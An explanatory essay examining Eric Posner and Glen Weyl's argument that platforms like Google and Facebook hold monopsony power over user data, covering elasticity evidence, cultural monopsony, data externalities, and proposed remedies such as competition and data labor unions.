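# Eric Posner on Tech Platforms as Monopsonists over User Data

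## How a dominant buyer could get data for nothing

In their 2018 book *Radical Markets*, legal scholar Eric Posner of the University of Chicago and economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research make five proposals for reforming markets, including one on personal data. That proposal rests on the claim that Google, Facebook and similar companies are dominant buyers of the data their users produce, and that their buying power helps keep the cash price of that data at zero. Economists call a buyer's market power monopsony. A monopsonist can push the price it pays below what competing buyers would have to offer.

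The argument contains three separate claims: that platforms have buying power over data, that this power explains why users receive no cash, and that reducing it would get users paid. Someone could accept the first and still think the price is zero for another reason.

Google and Facebook charge no fee to search or post. They record what users type, click and upload, and use the record to improve the service, train software and choose which advertisements to show. The free service is the users' payment in kind for this data. The philosopher Julian Jonker (2024), in *Is Data Labor?*, describes the typical business model as free services in exchange for behavioral data, which the company often gathers to sell its users' attention to advertisers.

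Users give platforms both data and attention. Data are non-rival, meaning that many firms can use the same record at once without using it up, whereas a person who spends an hour looking at one service cannot spend that hour on another. Some scholars treat attention as the thing traded. Newman (2026), in *Attention Capitalism*, describes firms that supply everyday digital services in exchange for ever larger amounts of it. Posner and Weyl base their claim on data. When they discuss in their book what Facebook would lose if users went on strike, they put the lost data on "the labor side" and the lost advertising revenue on "the consumer side". On that division, someone who looks at an advertisement is acting as a customer, and the missing wage is for data alone. But users receive one free service in exchange for both, so the zero price alone does not show how much of the service is compensation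 for data and how much is for attention.

### Where the idea came from

The idea predates the book. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), the computer scientist and writer Jaron Lanier described "siren servers", dominant platforms that gather their users' data without paying them. He wanted people to be paid for their posts and other contributions to online culture, and Posner and Weyl both credit him.

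The word monopsony entered the discussion through *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), a short paper for the American Economic Association by Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Leonard Goff, Diego Jiménez-Hernández, Lanier and Weyl. Posner was not a co-author. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues refer to "dominant data monopsonists" who have gained from the habit of treating data as free. They set out the proposal known as data as labor, under which users' data would count as work that earns pay rather than a by-product that firms may collect. Lanier and Weyl both worked at Microsoft, so the case against Google and Facebook came partly from inside a rival. The paper is open about this interest, with thanks to Microsoft's chief executive for his encouragement and a remark that a firm like Microsoft might benefit if users came to see themselves as producers. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues also name Microsoft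 among the siren servers that profit from cheap data.

Posner's own contributions are the book, a Wall Street Journal article and a blog post. He and Weyl published the article on April 20, 2018. Posner (2018), in *Data as labor, and the Cambridge Analytica Scandal*, describes it as a discussion of data as labor and its implications for privacy. The blog post, which he wrote alone, introduces the idea of cultural monopsony and seems to be his most distinctive contribution. He came to the subject from the study of employers. *Antitrust Remedies for Labor Market Power*, by Naidu, Posner and Weyl, examines how competition law could counter firms' power over ordinary wages.

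### Ordinary monopsony

Dagan (2019), in a review of *Radical Markets*, quotes the book's definition of market power: "the ability of companies and individuals to affect prices in their favor." The British economist Joan Robinson introduced the word monopsony in 1933 for this power when buyers hold it. The word literally means a single buyer, but economists now use it more loosely. An employer may have many rivals and still have power over its workers if they do not regard the other jobs as close substitutes. This power depends on the supply elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when pay rises by one percent. When the elasticity is low, a buyer can cut pay and lose few suppliers.

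The size of the cut follows from a short calculation. Let v be the marginal value of data, that is, the extra revenue a platform gains from one more unit, and let w be what the platform pays for a unit. At pay w the platform receives Q(w) units, so its profit is (v − w)·Q(w). A small raise does two things. It draws in more data, and on each new unit the platform earns v − w. It also makes every unit that the platform was already getting more expensive. Profit is highest where the gain and the cost balance:

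(v − w)·Q′(w) = Q(w)

Here Q′(w) is the number of extra units that each extra dollar of pay brings in. Multiplying both sides by w/Q(w) turns the left side into (v − w)·e, where e is the supply elasticity, and leaves w on the right. Solving for w gives

w = v·e/(1 + e)

The economist Wilbur Townsend derives the same equation for a single employer, with the worker's output in place of v, and contrasts the result with the competitive wage, which equals the worker's full output.

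Suppose a unit of data is worth $10 to the platform. The platform pays $8 if the elasticity is 4, and about $0.91 if it is 0.1. For comparison, Posner, in a blog post on *Antitrust Remedies for Labor Market Power*, cites research estimating an elasticity of roughly 0.5 to 3 in many ordinary labor markets. By the formula, workers in those markets would get between a third and three quarters of what their work brings in.

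None of these figures is zero, and none would be at any positive elasticity. With a constant elasticity, a buyer who pays nothing receives nothing, so the buyer always has a reason to offer something, if only a few cents. This textbook form of monopsony explains low pay, but not why Facebook's users supply data for no cash at all.

### How the best price can be zero

Users, by contrast, have reasons to hand over data even when no one pays them. They want to find a restaurant or see a friend's photographs, and doing so generates data. The example below, which Posner and Weyl do not use, assumes this.

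Suppose that users supply Q = 100 + 5w units of data, where w is now the cash paid per unit on top of the free service. Users supply 100 units in exchange for the service alone, and five more for each dollar of cash per unit. If the platform pays everyone the same rate, its profit is (v − w)(100 + 5w), leaving aside the cost of running the service.

| Cash pay per unit (w) | Units supplied | Profit if v = $10 | Profit if v = $30 |
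|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| $1 | 105 | $945 | $3,045 |
| $5 | 125 | $625 | $3,125 |
| $10 | 150 | $0 | $3,000 |

When a unit is worth $10, the platform does best by paying nothing. Raising the rate from zero to $1 would bring in five more units, each with a margin of $9, for a gain of $45. But the platform would also owe $1 on each of the hundred units it already gets without cash, so it would end up $55 worse off. When a unit is worth $30, the same raise increases profit, and the best rate is $5. In general, the best rate for a unit worth v is w = (v − 20)/2, and the platform pays cash only when v exceeds $20.

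Two features of the example are questionable. First, at v = $10 the solution is actually minus $5, meaning that the platform would like to charge users a fee, and the price is zero only because the example rules out fees. The most obvious candidate explanation for the absence of fees is that users expect online services to be free. Second, a monopsonist in this example starts to pay if the marginal value of data rises far enough. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues believe that machine learning, in which software learns from large numbers of examples of human behavior, has made user data much more valuable than it was when advertising was its main use. If they are right, the hundred units available for free may not be enough to keep the price at zero, and something else must be helping to keep it there.

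A single buyer can keep the cash rate at zero because no rival is bidding against it. With v = $10, if several platforms had to bid for the same data, each could profit by offering a little more than its rivals, and the bidding would push the cash rate toward $10.

### Cultural monopsony

Posner also points to a social norm. *On cultural monopsonies and data-as-labor* begins with amateurs who play softball in a public park while strangers enjoy the game for free. Posner imagines a rule under which a player could charge each spectator for what the player added to the show. He argues that better players would then come to the park and the audience would see better games. Collecting the money would be impractical, but Posner thinks this only partly explains why the players go unpaid. People would also frown on a player who asked for money. The playing does not count as work because the amateur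 is enjoying it, although a professional who does the same thing draws a salary.

He calls the resulting advantage a cultural monopsony, meaning buying power that rests on a norm that certain work should go unpaid. His main case is housework. Under the traditional view of the family, a wife who cleaned, cooked and raised children was not working in the way her husband was, and some judges described her services as "gratuitous". Another case, which follows an article by the law professor Kim Krawiec, is women who give eggs to fertility clinics. Under the norm, these women should donate their eggs and receive money only for medical bills, but no such norm applies to men who supply sperm. Posner also includes college athletes, because universities at the time gave them room, board and what he calls a nominal education in return for extraordinary amounts of labor.

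These cases are less alike than the shared label implies. Universities set the terms for athletes jointly, through the National Collegiate Athletic Association, and the egg companies that Posner mentions were facing a lawsuit for price fixing. Buyers who agree on a price can act much like a single buyer. Husbands and picnickers made no such agreement, and no husband was a dominant buyer of housework. A belief shared by buyers and sellers held the price down. Such a belief could survive in a market with many competing platforms, since breaking up Facebook would not by itself change whether people see posting a photograph as work. Cultural monopsony is therefore rather different from the power that the elasticity formula describes.

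Posner argues that people who use an internet service think of themselves as consumers, so they don't ask to be paid for their data. He argues that the companies would get better data if they paid cash for specific contributions. They sometimes do, for instance when they hire people to label photographs, but largely out of public view. Posner thinks it "very likely" that they withhold cash from ordinary users for fear of disrupting a cultural monopsony that benefits them.

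The numerical example shows why a platform might reason in this way. It assumed one rate for everybody, which is a strong assumption about companies that can measure each user's behavior separately. If the platform could instead offer cash only for data that it would not otherwise get, its best offer at v = $10 would be $5 a unit. It would gain 25 extra units and earn $125 on them, while the original hundred would still cost no cash. But if the other users heard about the payments and asked for $5 as well, paying all of them would cost $500, four times what the platform gained. If it had to pay for more than a quarter of the hundred units, it would have done better to pay nobody. On this account, the platform decides against paying even some users because it fears weakening the norm that keeps the hundred units free.

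Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues trace the norm to the early internet companies, which had plenty of venture capital but little idea of how to earn money, and sought users first. The free software movement and a Silicon Valley counterculture that believed information should be free taught people not to expect to pay. Google, and then Facebook, made their money from advertisements targeted with user data. Users got used to this exchange and continued to expect it as their data became more valuable for other purposes. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues see this as "an extreme version of the standard logic of monopsony". An ordinary monopsonist depresses wages, but a siren server does better still if its users never learn that they are producing anything of value, since users who knew would probably ask for money. Posner took a similar view in 2018, when he told the New York Times that "ordinary people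 haven't figured out how manipulated they are by these companies", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

This is a plausible account of why users don't ask for payment, but there is less support for it as an account of why platforms don't offer it. Posner cites no internal documents or testimony about the companies' motive. He infers it from the fact that they hire labelers quietly and pay users nothing, but a company that thought an individual user's data was worth very little would do the same.

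### Pay in kind, and the harm it may do

Posner and Weyl write that the monopsony power of siren servers "may be holding down wages for data laborers at 0", but they immediately add that the wage is more precisely the value of the services and entertainment that users receive. Posner makes the same concession in his blog post, where he describes both wives and internet users as paid, roughly speaking, in kind. Receiving nothing would itself be evidence of underpayment, but if the service is the wage, critics have to show that it is worth less to users than what they would earn in a competitive market.

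Part of the complaint, however, is about the form of payment rather than its amount. A user who carefully corrects a clumsy machine translation gets the same free service as one who never bothers. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues accept that users barter data for services, but they repeat Lanier's objection that this barter does not target its rewards. In the example, the free service was enough to obtain the first hundred units but not the hundred-and-first. *Radical Markets* compares the arrangement to feudalism and calls it "technofeudalism". In a passage collected in Goodreads' *Radical Markets Quotes*, the book describes lords who guaranteed their serfs safety and enough of the crop to live on, but kept all the gain when the harvest fetched a good price. Siren servers, on this view, similarly provide useful and enjoyable services but keep the market value of the data.

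The critics derive two harms from this. The first is that platforms receive less and worse data than they would if they paid. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues describe how companies avoid paying the people best placed to help. Some send the task to strangers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who know little of the context. Others make users do the work as a condition of the service, as reCAPTCHA does when it asks website visitors to label images before it lets them in. The free model also skews the kind of data available. People give away records of their shopping and leisure, but firms hold the records that would help software do productive work and will not give them away. In 2018 Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues suggested this as a possible reason why artificial intelligence had so far added little to productivity.

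Later events weaken the strongest reading of that suggestion. Jonker attributes the dramatic improvement of language models and chatbots partly to the size of their training data, and notes growing complaints from people who supplied such data without consent or compensation. Developers evidently made a lot of progress with data they had not paid for, but that doesn't establish whether they would have made more progress, or made it faster, by paying.

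The other alleged harm is to distribution. Posner writes of "a massive transfer of wealth from ordinary people to the tech titans." In the example with v = $10, competing buyers would pay $10 a unit and receive 150 units, while the single buyer pays nothing and receives 100. The single buyer keeps $1,000 that users would otherwise have received for those 100 units, which is purely a transfer. The 50 missing units are a net loss of about $250, because the platform would have gained $500 from them and supplying them would have cost users about $250 in trouble and lost privacy. The transfer to real platforms would be smaller, because they would have to recover the cost of the service from somewhere.

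As evidence of the transfer, Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues cite the finances of the technology companies. Facebook, Google and Microsoft had market values similar to or greater than Walmart's, with between a tenth and a hundredth of the employees. Labor's share of income at these firms was, by what they call primitive estimates, a small fraction of the traditional 60 to 70 percent. These figures are consistent with the transfer, but they could have other explanations. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues acknowledge that computing power, skilled programmers and the advantage of having everyone's friends on one network all contribute to the revenue, and they leave open how much of it comes from data.

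Posner and Weyl place both harms in a longer history. Karl Marx expected capitalists to hold wages below the value that workers produced. The economist John Roemer later showed that this is very unlikely where employers compete for workers. Posner and Weyl reply that it should be expected where employers conspire or where a single employer is powerful enough to do it alone. They cite the economic historian Robert Allen's finding that British wages hardly rose in the early decades of industrialization, before there were unions, and that both wages and productivity grew faster afterwards. They admit that too much else was changing to establish clear causes.

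In an NPR report by Stacey Vanek Smith, Weyl estimated that most people should be getting roughly a thousand dollars a year for their data.

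## Whether buyer power explains the zero price

Weyl's figure of a thousand dollars a year could be right only if platforms paid far less for data than the data are worth to them. The measurements offered in 2018 as evidence of such buyer power came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace and a Microsoft program that rewards people for searching with Bing.

### What the elasticity studies measured

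On Mechanical Turk, "requesters" post tasks such as tagging an image, and workers choose among them. In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018) estimated how much more readily workers take a task when it pays more. They collected records of more than 700,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017 and used how quickly each batch disappeared as a sign of workers' willingness to accept it. Requesters may pay more for tedious or urgent jobs, which would distort a simple comparison of pay and speed. The researchers therefore trained software to predict each batch's pay and duration from its description and other details, then checked whether batches that paid more than predicted also disappeared faster than predicted. They did, but only slightly, with a one percent rise in pay shortening the wait by about 0.08 percent.

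Dube and colleagues also reanalyzed five experiments that had set pay at random. In one, workers were offered either three or five cents to judge whether an Amazon review was positive. At three cents, 357 of 600 accepted, and at five cents, 371 of 600 did. Pay was two thirds higher in the second group, and acceptances were four percent higher. In the published version, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) put the supply elasticity at "around 0.1" by both methods. In the working paper, they calculate that workers received less than 20 percent of what they produced if requesters used all their power.

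Another of the five experiments bears more directly on a price of zero. Researchers asked workers to think of uses for a brick. Of the 131 workers offered nothing, 68 did the task, compared with 82 of the 118 offered 25 cents. These workers had earlier asked to hear about future jobs, so some may have hoped for paid work later. Still, about half of those offered nothing worked for no cash in a marketplace that people visit to earn money. The previous section's example similarly assumed that platform users supplied the first hundred units without cash.

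The Bing evidence is much thinner. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues wrote that they were studying a program that pays loyalty points for searches, and that the number of searches by its active users responded even less to pay than work on Mechanical Turk did. They gave no figures and do not seem to have published the study. Arrieta Ibarra's doctoral thesis, *Essays on artificial intelligence in personalized markets* (2020), covers other subjects, and a 2023 CV of his co-author Jiménez Hernández lists no such work. The program's design may also have held the estimate down. Segarra (2017) reported in *Microsoft Will Pay You to Use Bing Instead of Google* that members at the first level could earn points on only 10 searches a day and those at the second on 50. A higher rate gives members who have already reached their limit no reason to search more.

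Neither group is much like people posting on Facebook. Mechanical Turk workers compare tasks to earn money, whereas Facebook users produce most of their data while doing something else. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argue that a siren server must have more power than a small requester, whose workers can easily take another task. That is plausible, but it is an inference from one kind of supplier to another. Low elasticity also undercuts their claim that monopsony blocks large productivity gains. At an elasticity of 0.1, doubling the pay brings in only about 7 percent more data. Underpayment would then move a lot of money from users to platforms but reduce output only slightly, unless better pay improved the quality of the data.

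A recent experiment comes closer to the users of a dominant platform. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, recruited 2,354 desktop internet users, almost all of whom used Google, and offered some of them money to switch to Bing for two weeks. A payment of $1 raised Bing's share among the Google users to 31 percent, $10 raised it to 64 percent and $25 to 74 percent. When the researchers asked another group to choose a search engine and offered no payment, only 1.2 percent of Google users picked Bing.

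So a $1 payment had a large effect, and raising it to $10 only doubled Bing's share. Many people evidently prefer Google so weakly that a small payment can get them to switch. The participants take surveys for money, so they may care more about a dollar than most people do. But the result suggests that a rival with a valuable use for searchers could win many of them with cash, and Microsoft, the smaller competitor, does pay. This fits the view that competition gets users something, though perhaps not very much.

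### Payment in kind without monopsony

Cash pay can also be zero in a market where no platform has any power. Suppose a user's data bring in $10 a month and the service costs $7 a month to run. Competing platforms would have to pass the remaining $3 on to users, in cash or through a better service. If the service costs $10, nothing remains to pass on, and if it costs $12, users would owe $2.

The economist Joshua Gans made a related objection to Posner and Weyl in 2018, in Digitopoly's *It is far from clear that requiring payments for data makes sense*. He complained that such proposals do not follow through what pay for data would do to the price of the service. His model has a single platform and a user who gets v(x) from the service when supplying an amount x of data, at a cost of c for each unit in inconvenience and lost privacy. The platform can charge a fee of up to

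p = v(x) − c·x

which leaves the user with no net gain. Now suppose that a law makes the platform pay t per unit. The service has become more attractive by t·x, so the platform raises its fee by t·x and gets all the money back. If users can also choose how much data to supply, the outcome is worse. They supply more than is worth the trouble because they are paid for it, the fee rises to match, and they still end up with nothing extra.

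Google and Facebook charge no fee, so Gans also considers a platform that earns money from advertising. Such a platform might choose to pay for additional data, or it might pay nothing because the service already attracts as much data as the platform can profitably use. In that case, a law that forced it to pay would work like a minimum wage. Users could gain, but the platform would use less data, and people who like what it does with their data, such as improving recommendations, could lose.

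This is a strong objection to mandatory payment but a weaker one to the monopsony account. Gans assumes a monopolist throughout, and in his fee-charging case the platform recovers the payments because it has no competitors. His argument is therefore mainly about whether users would get paid if a law required it while the platform kept its power. Whether a competitive market would pay users nothing depends on the cost of the service, and large, lasting profits would suggest that money is left over after covering it.

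It would also be a coincidence if costs and revenue balanced so exactly that the right price was zero for search, email and social networks alike. *The Specialness of Zero* (Gans 2022) offers a reason why a monopolist might stop at exactly zero. People can ignore a product they don't want, so nobody values it at less than zero, but many people may value it at exactly zero. A platform that paid users even a cent would attract all of these people, and they might bring in less than they cost. In this model, moving from monopoly to competition can push the price below zero, so that users get paid. Market power is then part of the reason for the zero price, although Gans finds that the zero price can be better for society than the negative one.

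### When one person's data reveal another's

Users may also accept very little for their data because others have already given away much of the same information. Economists call the effect of one person's data on other people a data externality. One driver's location records show how bad the traffic is for everyone nearby, and one shopper's purchases help a store guess what similar shoppers will pay.

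Two users with similar habits might each lose $10 worth of privacy if both share their data, and $8 if only the other does. A user who expects the other to share will lose $8 anyway. Sharing too adds only $2 to that loss, so an offer of slightly over $2 is enough. The platform can therefore get both sets of data for about $4, although the users together lose $20 worth of privacy. If the data are worth $12 to the platform, it makes a profit of about $8, but the platform and users combined are $8 worse off. If the users decided together, they would refuse any total below $20, which is more than the data are worth to the platform, so no sale would take place.

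In *The Economics of Social Data*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2021) work out a general version in which a firm without rivals pays consumers cash for information about their tastes and sells it to a producer that can use it to set prices. The firm has to compensate each consumer only for the harm she suffers from her own disclosure, not for what other people's data reveal about her or what hers reveal about them. As the number of consumers grows, each one's data add less information, so the firm can pay her less, and in the limit it keeps the entire value of the information. Bergemann and colleagues cite parallel work by Daron Acemoglu and coauthors on when such a market leads to too much data sharing among users who differ in their concerns about privacy.

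The externality and buyer power can both hold down what users are paid. In the example, the externality reduces the minimum each user would accept to $2. A single buyer can offer exactly that, while competing buyers might have to offer more. Most platforms pay in kind, so a platform could get the data without paying cash by offering a free service worth more than $2 to each user. Bergemann and colleagues believe that paying with services instead of money would complicate their model but leave the externality essentially unchanged.

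One user's data can also benefit other users by improving the service. Cong and Mayer account for this benefit in *Antitrust, Regulation, and User Union in the Era of Digital Platforms and Big Data*, and find that platforms may collect too little data as well as too much. So a low price for data does not by itself show that platforms harm users by collecting it.

### Why more buyers might not raise the price

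In an ordinary labor market, competition raises wages because a worker who takes one job gives up another. The previous section's example, in which rival platforms bid the price of data up toward $10, relied on the same logic. But data are non-rival, so a user who has given a birth date or a list of favorite films to one platform can also give it to a second, which doesn't need to outbid the first.

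In *Competing Data Intermediaries*, the economist Shota Ichihashi models firms that pay consumers for data and resell it to other businesses. Suppose one firm already has a person's purchase history. A rival could offer more money for it, but the person would then sell to both firms, and competition to resell identical records would drive the resale price to zero. A rival that foresees this makes no offer, so the first firm can pay as little as if it had no competitors. The model has other possible outcomes, some better for consumers. The low-payment outcome depends on both firms reselling the same information. Google and Facebook mostly keep their data and sell targeted advertising space, so a rival's copy would not make their own worthless, although two platforms that can target the same person do compete for the same advertisers.

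*On Three-Layer Data Markets* (Fallah, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Its market consists of a user, several platforms and a business that buys data from the platforms. Each platform offers the user a service and decides how much random noise to add to the user's data before selling them, which gives the user some privacy. The user joins whichever platforms are worth the loss of privacy. When the business values data highly, all the platforms enter the market and the user joins them all. But the platforms add only as much noise as they need to keep the user, and when there are two platforms, a user who cares enough about privacy ends up with no net gain. The business gains because it pays each platform only for what that platform's data add to the rest. More platforms increase the total benefit, but not necessarily the benefit to the user.

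This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that users receive services and never cash, so the model cannot show whether competition would lead platforms to start paying. The second is that the platforms' data are substitutes for one another. The result might differ if a business needed both sets of data to learn anything useful.

Having several buyers can even weaken the incentive to pay for quality. The basic model in *Competitive Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources* (Westenbroek, Dong and colleagues, 2019) assumes that every person supplies data to every firm and that firms can pay people to take more care. When one firm pays for more accurate data, the others get the improvement too, so each has a reason to let someone else pay. An exclusive contract, in which the seller promises not to supply anyone else, would prevent this free-riding.

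Attention is different because it can go to only one service at a time, so platforms that compete for it have to outbid one another. They bid with better services, fewer advertisements and sometimes money, though the money may not go to users. According to Allcott and colleagues, Google spends $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and Android devices. It evidently considers access to searchers worth that much, and it pays the companies that control the access.

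### How much a user's data are worth

All of this matters less if there is little money to share. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported a net profit of about $60 billion for 2025, or roughly $17 for each of the 3.5 billion or so people who used at least one of its apps on a typical day. This is far below Weyl's thousand dollars, although his estimate covered all of a person's data, not only Meta's share, and Meta earns much more from an American than from its average user. Journalists at the time also expected small sums. Axios wrote in *A growing idea* (2018) that users would probably get "just a few dollars to start".

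The $17 is still evidence against the simplest form of the payment-in-kind explanation, because Meta has a large amount left after covering the cost of its service. More competition would probably transfer part of this to users through cash, better services or fewer advertisements. But only part of the $17 is a return on data, since programmers, computers and the network of users also contribute to the profit.

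Even that part would be an average, whereas competing buyers pay for what one more unit adds, which can be far less. Suppose, for illustration, that all of Meta's profit comes from data and equals k·ln(N), where N is the number of users and k is a constant. The average profit per user is then k·ln(N)/N, while one more user adds about k/N, so the average is ln(N) times the marginal value. For 3.5 billion users, ln(N) is about 22, so an average of $17 a year would imply a marginal value of about 77 cents.

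Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues dispute that returns fall so steeply. They accept that more data soon add little to a single estimate, such as the average age of a site's visitors. But they argue that machine learning can be applied to harder tasks as data accumulate, and that some of these tasks are impossible to begin without a very large number of examples. If the harder tasks are also more valuable, returns may fall only gradually, or even rise. If returns rose, however, the marginal value would be higher than the average, and a platform that paid every user the marginal value would pay out more than it earned from the data.

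The best direct measurement comes from search, and it supports the skeptics' view. Allcott and colleagues used Bing's internal records to measure how results for new queries improved as Bing gathered more data. They found a logarithmic relationship, like the one in the illustration. They estimate that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing's results that users click from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. They describe this analysis as more speculative than their experiment. It also covers only a single, mature task and does not test whether more data would make new kinds of software possible.

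Estimates also depend on who has bargaining power. In his thesis, Arrieta Ibarra used Uber data to simulate a ride-sharing market in which drivers held all the market power. He found that they could charge up to 47 percent of Uber's revenue for the data they generate, or as much as about $30 a day per driver, which he presents as an upper bound. The figure also applies to people who are already paid to drive, and who each produce many hours of records that Uber needs to set prices and match rides. The legal scholar Maurice Stucke told a Canadian parliamentary committee that any figure for what Facebook owes its users "could be quite arbitrary" because there was no robust market to set it (openparliament.ca, 2018).

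### Who gets paid when data are sold

Some markets for personal data exist. Bergemann and colleagues mention Nielsen, the audience-measurement company, which pays people for access to their browsing and purchases. Nielsen has no popular free service to offer in exchange, so it has to offer money.

The demand for text to train AI models has created another market, but the money usually goes to whoever controls a large collection. In 2024 Reuters reported that Reddit, a discussion site whose users write nearly all of its content, had agreed to let Google train AI on its posts for about $60 million a year. The users got no share of the fee. Reddit had about 73 million daily users then, so an equal division would have given each of them less than a dollar a year. That figure comes from an actual deal with a large buyer, and it is much closer to the 77 cents of the illustration than to a thousand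 dollars. But Google is one of the buyers accused of having too much power, so the price may be lower than a competitive one.

Publishers are now making the monopsony complaint themselves. For years they let Google copy their pages for its search index, and Google paid them in kind by sending them readers. Google now also shows AI Overviews, which are generated answers that appear above the search results. Singh and Scott Morton (2025), in *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google*, call these a "decisive break" from the earlier arrangement and analyze Google's position as monopsony power. Publishers may be able to prove such a claim more easily than users can. The price users receive for their data has always been zero, which has many possible explanations, whereas publishers can count the readers Google sends them. If that number falls while Google makes more use of their work,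 and withholding the work would still hurt publishers too much, buyer power becomes much harder to dismiss as the reason.

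## Remedies through competition, data unions and regulation

Posner and Weyl want internet users to get paid for their data by having other buyers for it, or a union to bargain for them, rather than by relying on lawsuits. Porter (2018), in *Shouldn't you be paid for your data?*, reported their estimate that the median household of four would gain $20,000 a year if artificial intelligence grew to 10 percent of the economy and big-data companies paid two thirds of their income for data. Posner and Weyl took the two-thirds figure from labor's share of income in the whole economy, so it is more of a target than a forecast.

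### Rivals that pay

Posner told the New York Times in 2018 that the lack of payment for user data was "an opportunity for other companies to enter" and offer users money, according to IAPP's *Should tech companies pay for user data?* If enough users accepted, Google and Facebook would have to match the offer or improve their services. Openly advertised payments might also weaken the norm behind cultural monopsony by showing people that companies would pay for their data.

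Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues looked for rivals to Facebook and Google among companies that were already large. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft mostly had other business models and lagged behind in the race for data to train AI, so giving users more of the gains might help them catch up. Microsoft employed two of the paper's authors, Lanier and Weyl. Startups such as Meeco had formed around similar ideas, but the paper doubted that a small company could succeed without a significant partnership with one of the large ones, because companies with the most data have an advantage in AI.

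OpenAI has since entered the market as the sort of newcomer that the competition remedy needs, but it could take much of its data from the open web without paying the people who produced it. Li, Vincent and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Dimensions of Data Labor* that developers were able to build ChatGPT and the image generator Dall-E, both OpenAI products, because they could scrape text and artwork from billions of web pages. A rival will pay users only for data that it can't get more cheaply elsewhere.

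An incumbent can also buy a rival before it becomes a threat. Posner and Weyl complain in Chapter 4 of *Radical Markets* that antitrust authorities have allowed most mergers between dominant technology firms and younger companies that might have disrupted them. Schrepel reprints the passage in *The Very Best of "Radical Markets"*. Their examples are Google buying Waze and DeepMind, Facebook buying Instagram and WhatsApp, and Microsoft buying Skype and LinkedIn. They accept that such deals give startups money and a faster path to market. But the next serious competitor may come from a different business, as Facebook did when it began to compete with Google for attention and advertising, so they want officials to think more like venture capitalists and consider markets that don't exist yet. The passage is about innovation and competition in general, and Posner and Weyl do not claim in it that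 blocking these deals would have raised the price of data.

In the same chapter, Posner and Weyl allow for "natural monopsonies", industries in which preventing a dominant buyer would do more harm than good, and they see a crucial role for unions and labor law in those industries. Weyl told ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that he would always prefer antitrust where it can work, because a union is itself a "concentrated, largely discretionary locus of power". He had also said that Facebook should "probably be nationalized", which he admitted was partly at odds with the book.

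### How a data strike would work

In their book, Posner and Weyl propose a data labor union for platforms that competition cannot discipline. The union would bargain with platforms for its members and could withhold their data. It would recruit members by promising them higher payments and, once it had enough of them, threaten Facebook or Google with a strike. In the simplest version, it would ask members to stay off the platform for a day. In a more elaborate one, members would reach their accounts through the union's own platform, and the union would close or limit that access until the company agreed to pay. Ordinary unions struggle to stop members from crossing a picket line, but this one could enforce the strike electronically. Posner and Weyl thought that an internet service provider could already organize such an action in 2018.

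If users went on strike, the company would lose both data and advertising revenue, as if car workers could refuse to buy cars as well as build them. Posner and Weyl also expect network effects to help the strikers, because people would be embarrassed to keep using Facebook while all their friends were on strike. This is persuasive once most of a person's friends have joined, but until then the same network effects would keep people on Facebook, where their friends still are. Network effects would do little for a strike against Google, since nobody sees who is searching.

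The two losses would also be very unequal. Take the earlier illustration, in which all of Meta's profit comes from data and equals k·ln(N) for N users. If a share s of the users withdrew their data, the annual loss per striker would be

−k·ln(1 − s)/(s·N)

With k/N at about 77 cents, this is 92 cents when 30 percent of users strike, $1.07 when half do and $1.98 when 90 percent do. Even $1.98 a year is only about half a cent a day. Meta's 2025 revenue, nearly all from advertising, was about $200 billion, or roughly 16 cents a day for each daily user. If the illustration is close to right, a data strike would work mainly as a consumer boycott.

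Data strikes seem to work better against smaller systems. In a simulation with a moderate-sized dataset, a strike by about 30 percent of users erased roughly half the gains from personalization. But the platforms Posner and Weyl most want to confront have the most data to fall back on. These platforms would also keep the records they had already collected, and any software trained on that data, unless union members could force them to delete both.

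Li and colleagues add that people can't withhold data they don't know they are producing, such as the image labels they supply when they complete a reCAPTCHA test. They note that users can also put pressure on a company by feeding it misleading data or by deliberately giving good data to a competitor. Giving data to a competitor would combine the union with the entry remedy. Posner and Weyl similarly suggest that a union might share its members' data among many digital companies, so that the data would not accumulate in one place. In Cong and Mayer's model, a firm that has to share its data with rivals still bears the cost of collecting them but gets only part of the benefit, so it collects too little. This gives some support for leaving the sharing to a union.

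Between strikes, the union would vet its members, certify the quality of their data and help them develop their skills without taking up too much of their time. Posner and Weyl compare this with the industrial unions that screened workers and vouched for what they produced. Certification could raise pay even without a strike, since a platform has more reason to pay for a corrected translation if someone reliable has checked it.

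A data union with all these powers would itself be a gatekeeper. During a strike, it could lock members out of their own messages and photographs, even if they disagreed with the strike. Posner and Weyl admit that data unions "might abuse their authority", as traditional unions might, but judge that the gains outweigh the losses as long as no market for data labor exists. Posner told the University of Chicago Law School that all the book's proposals could be gamed, so reforms should start as experiments in a narrow area.

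### Union or cartel

Independent sellers who agree on a price risk a cartel charge, so a million people who agreed not to supply data for less than a certain amount would need a reason why the rule did not apply to them. Posner and Weyl address this in half a sentence, saying that an internet provider organizing a strike would have to structure itself as a labor union to avoid antitrust charges. Even with that structure, it might still face them.

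American unions once had the same problem. According to the FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Exemption of Protected Labor Activity by Workers*, twelve of the first thirteen successful lawsuits under the Sherman Act, the antitrust law of 1890, were against unions. Congress responded with the Clayton Act of 1914, which declares that human labor "is not a commodity or article of commerce". Courts read that law narrowly, so Congress passed the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932. The two laws create the labor exemption, which shields genuine labor organizations from antitrust liability when they bargain over pay and conditions. The Clayton Act protects people who stop working and people who "cease to patronize" a company during a labor dispute, so it could in principle cover both halves of a data strike.

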